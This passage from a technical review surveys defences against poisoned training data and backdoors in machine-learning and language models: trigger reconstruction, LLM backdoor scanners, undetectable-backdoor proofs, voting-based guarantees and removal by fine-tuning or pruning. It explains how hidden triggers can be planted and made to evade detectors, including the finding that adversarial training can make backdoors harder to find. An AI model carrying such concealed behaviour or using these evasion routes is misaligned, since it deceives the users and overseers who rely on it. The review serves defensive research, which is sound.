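| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 36% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the effects of the informed judge and of rewording marginal. That understates the effect of rewording, which cut the preference for Reagan by more than two thirds, but no defence worked for all four targets. The classifier was also weak, sorting examples into five classes with about 30 per cent accuracy, against 20 per cent for guessing.

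Unless stated otherwise, every example in these datasets was poisoned, so spectral signatures and clustering had no clean majority to compare the poison with. A customer who buys a whole dataset from one dishonest supplier would have the same problem, unlike a developer whose web data includes a few hundred bad pages. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the poison's effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, which wasn't the case for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

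Questioning the finished models worked better than filtering. A language model judging the answers found something odd in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a backdoor in an image classifier without using the poisoned data. For each label *t*, it searches for a mask *M* and a pattern *P* that

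minimise Σ *L*(*F*((1 − *M*)*x* + *MP*; θ), *t*) + λ × (size of *M*),

where the sum runs over a set of clean images *x*. The mask determines which pixels to replace, and the pattern supplies their new values. The first term favours patches that make the model give every image the label *t*, the second favours small patches, and λ sets the balance. Suppose a digit classifier needs a patch of about 100 pixels to turn any image into a 1, a 2 or most other digits, but only 10 pixels to turn any image into a 0. The defender would then suspect a backdoor that makes the model answer 0.

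The method assumes the model has few labels and the trigger is small. It can also raise a false alarm over a natural backdoor, which nobody planted. Language models are much harder to search because both the trigger and the attacker's chosen output can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. A search algorithm also can't adjust a token gradually, the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness.

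### Detectors for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, with 510 different settings for choosing the next tokens. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
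2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It tries out the ten best-scoring strings and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

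The researchers tested the method on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a hostile sentence after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 100 false alarms among 10,000 clean models.

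The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

But the scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training data, and every trigger in the tests was a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the memorisation assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. This suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone may not show up as easily in a model's output, though it wasn't a test of the full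 scanner.

The scanner can search without knowing the attacker's aim, but its last step requires some knowledge of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so other behaviours would need their own tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so customers cannot use it on models they can reach only through an online service. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

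#### Recognising a trigger among many candidates

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but strings of this kind also work on models without a backdoor.

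Testing candidate triggers one at a time worked better. The researchers tested about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, so the result shows that a defender could often recognise it, but not that they would come across it.

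There were also many false positives. In one model, 97 per cent of the random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so the fact that the trigger ranked first was not evidence that it was real. A check on the model's internals removed most of these. It measured how strongly the input was linked to the parameters behind a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and real triggers weakened this link more than most other strings did.

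Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97 per cent of the time. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe tools for working out such a trigger from the behaviour it causes. The tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

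#### Comparing a model with its base

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for the kind of poisoning that PoisonForge tests, not for a trigger. In this kind of poisoning, a fine-tuned model adds a chosen word or sentence whenever it does a certain task. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their next-token probabilities differ most. It then samples answers from both models and flags the fine-tuned one if some wording appears in at least 60 per cent of its answers to a task but never in the base model's.

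The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. It identified 45 of the 53 attacks that put the attacker's content into at least 60 per cent of answers. It also flagged 1 of 30 clean models, one that had picked up a habit of writing "make sure". The detection rate for strong attacks is high partly because the researchers used the same 60 per cent threshold to define a successful attack and to trigger an alarm.

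The defender needs a trustworthy base model for comparison. Without that comparison, the second step detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models when told which task to check, but also raised false alarms on 28 of the 30 clean ones. The poisoned task must also be on the defender's list. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea took it off, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

More varied training data can also make poisoning harder to detect. The method identified the right task in 8 of 12 models when the harmless data came from 20 tasks, but in at most 2 when it came from 40 or 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but generating the answers took more than three times as much computation.

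#### What TrojAI concluded

The TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, compared two ways of finding backdoors in finished models. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models to compare them with, but in large models the traces became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, takes much more computation. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked for images often failed for language and needed a lot of adaptation.

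For large language models, they conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible. Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases, because leaked training data can make the search manageable. The conclusion is more accurate for triggers that depend on a topic or on the course of a conversation.

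### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these detectors rely on some trace that the backdoor leaves. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can build a backdoor so that nobody could find such a trace in a reasonable time. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

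One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether certain small details of the application form a valid signature, and reverses the decision if they do. The bank can test millions of applications without finding a valid signature, and without the key it would have to forge one. This hides the backdoor from someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers, but someone who examines the model itself might notice the added component.

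Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which computes many randomly chosen features of the input and learns how much weight to give each. The company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data, but chooses the supposedly random numbers according to a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

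The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker carries out the training, or at least controls its random numbers. Supplying poisoned data isn't enough.
- The defender has limited computing time, which grows only polynomially with the size of the model.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Nobody has proved this.
- For a defender with full access, the proofs cover random Fourier features and a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, not large language models.

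The result therefore rules out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but not one that finds most of the backdoors attackers actually plant. Goldwasser and colleagues think methods such as spectral signatures would probably detect backdoors planted through poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* weakens that argument because its data evaded spectral signatures, but evading the known tests falls far short of being provably undetectable.

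They also suggest defences that don't involve detection. The bank could supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed training algorithm. Producing the proof would take the company far more work than the training, and the idea doesn't suit a bank that relies on the company to choose the algorithm. The bank could also add random noise to each application to disrupt the attacker's small changes, but this would work only if the bank knows roughly how large they are.

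### Proving that a little poison made no difference

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit what poison can do instead of looking for it. With 50 models, their method works like this:

1. A hash of each training example determines which of 50 parts it goes into.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, with fixed random numbers, so that the same part always produces the same model.
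3. The 50 models vote on each answer.

An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the vote is 36 to 14, ten inserted examples can at most change it to 26 to 24, so the answer stays the same. An eleventh could produce a tie, and the tie-breaking rule would then determine the answer. In general, the guarantee covers any number of insertions smaller than half the lead.

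Altering an existing example counts as removing one and inserting another. This can affect two parts, so the same vote guarantees the answer against only five alterations. Using a hash to divide the examples also matters, because if the developer divided them by their position in a list, one insertion could push all the later examples into different parts.

The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. But it doesn't show that the answer is right, since 36 models can give the same wrong answer.

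Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10. The two datasets are similar in size, but handwritten digits are easier to learn, so each model needs fewer examples and the developer can train more models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that, in general, a dataset of *N* examples can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, where *n* is the number of clean examples that even the best algorithm needs to get an answer right. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several models, but if the conjecture is true, such refinements cannot go much beyond that limit.

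#### Why this does not yet work for language models

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor. To guarantee that 250 inserted documents couldn't change an answer, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens among them would leave each with less than 12 billion, and the developer would have to run every question through all 501.

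Voting also requires a fixed set of possible answers, whereas 501 language models asked for a poem would write 501 different poems. They could vote on one token at a time, but several words are often equally suitable, so many votes would be close, and changing one token could change the rest of the text. The guarantee also holds only up to a certain number of poisoned documents, and one attacker can publish thousands. Assigning whole websites to parts would make the limit apply to websites instead, which are harder to create in large numbers but still not very expensive.

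Splitting the data might stop an attack that the guarantee doesn't cover. With 50 parts, 250 poisoned documents would average five per part, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100 per model. But the developer would end up with 50 weaker models instead of one strong one.

### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, but the experiments on later training showed that it removes only some backdoors. In the rent model, training on clean advertisements without the odd phrase leaves *v* at −6, however long the training lasts.

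Knowing the trigger makes fine-tuning much more effective. If the defender adds the phrase to advertisements for flats with 3 rooms and the correct rent of 9, each example moves *v* 2 per cent closer to zero at the learning rate used earlier. After 250 examples, *v* is about −0.04. But training with incomplete knowledge of the trigger can backfire. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the *Sleeper Agents* study found that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect.

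As in the two-step repair described earlier, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can try to remove the backdoor by planting a known one and then removing that. Lin, Yu and colleagues found in *Backdoor Collapse* that the known and unknown backdoors come together in the model's internal representations, which may explain why training that restores normal answers can affect both.

Pruning removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than the model's useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this with backdoors that made models answer harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the average attack success rate from about 21 to 10 per cent. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test, which is a heavy loss for a product.

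Pruning half of the attention heads or half of the other main layers cut the success rate of backdoors that made models' answers negative in tone from 46 to about 26 per cent, but it also lowered the knowledge score from 58 to about 44 per cent. Pruning 90 per cent raised the success rate to between 61 and 81 per cent and lowered the knowledge score to the level of guessing. Reese and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor without damaging the model and be certain that it is completely gone.

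Retraining from scratch removes the manipulation if the new data, code and starting parameters are clean. It is also the most expensive repair, and a customer who bought only the finished model can't do it. A developer who can't tell which documents are poisoned may have to drop everything from a suspect source, which requires provenance records that show which documents came from it.
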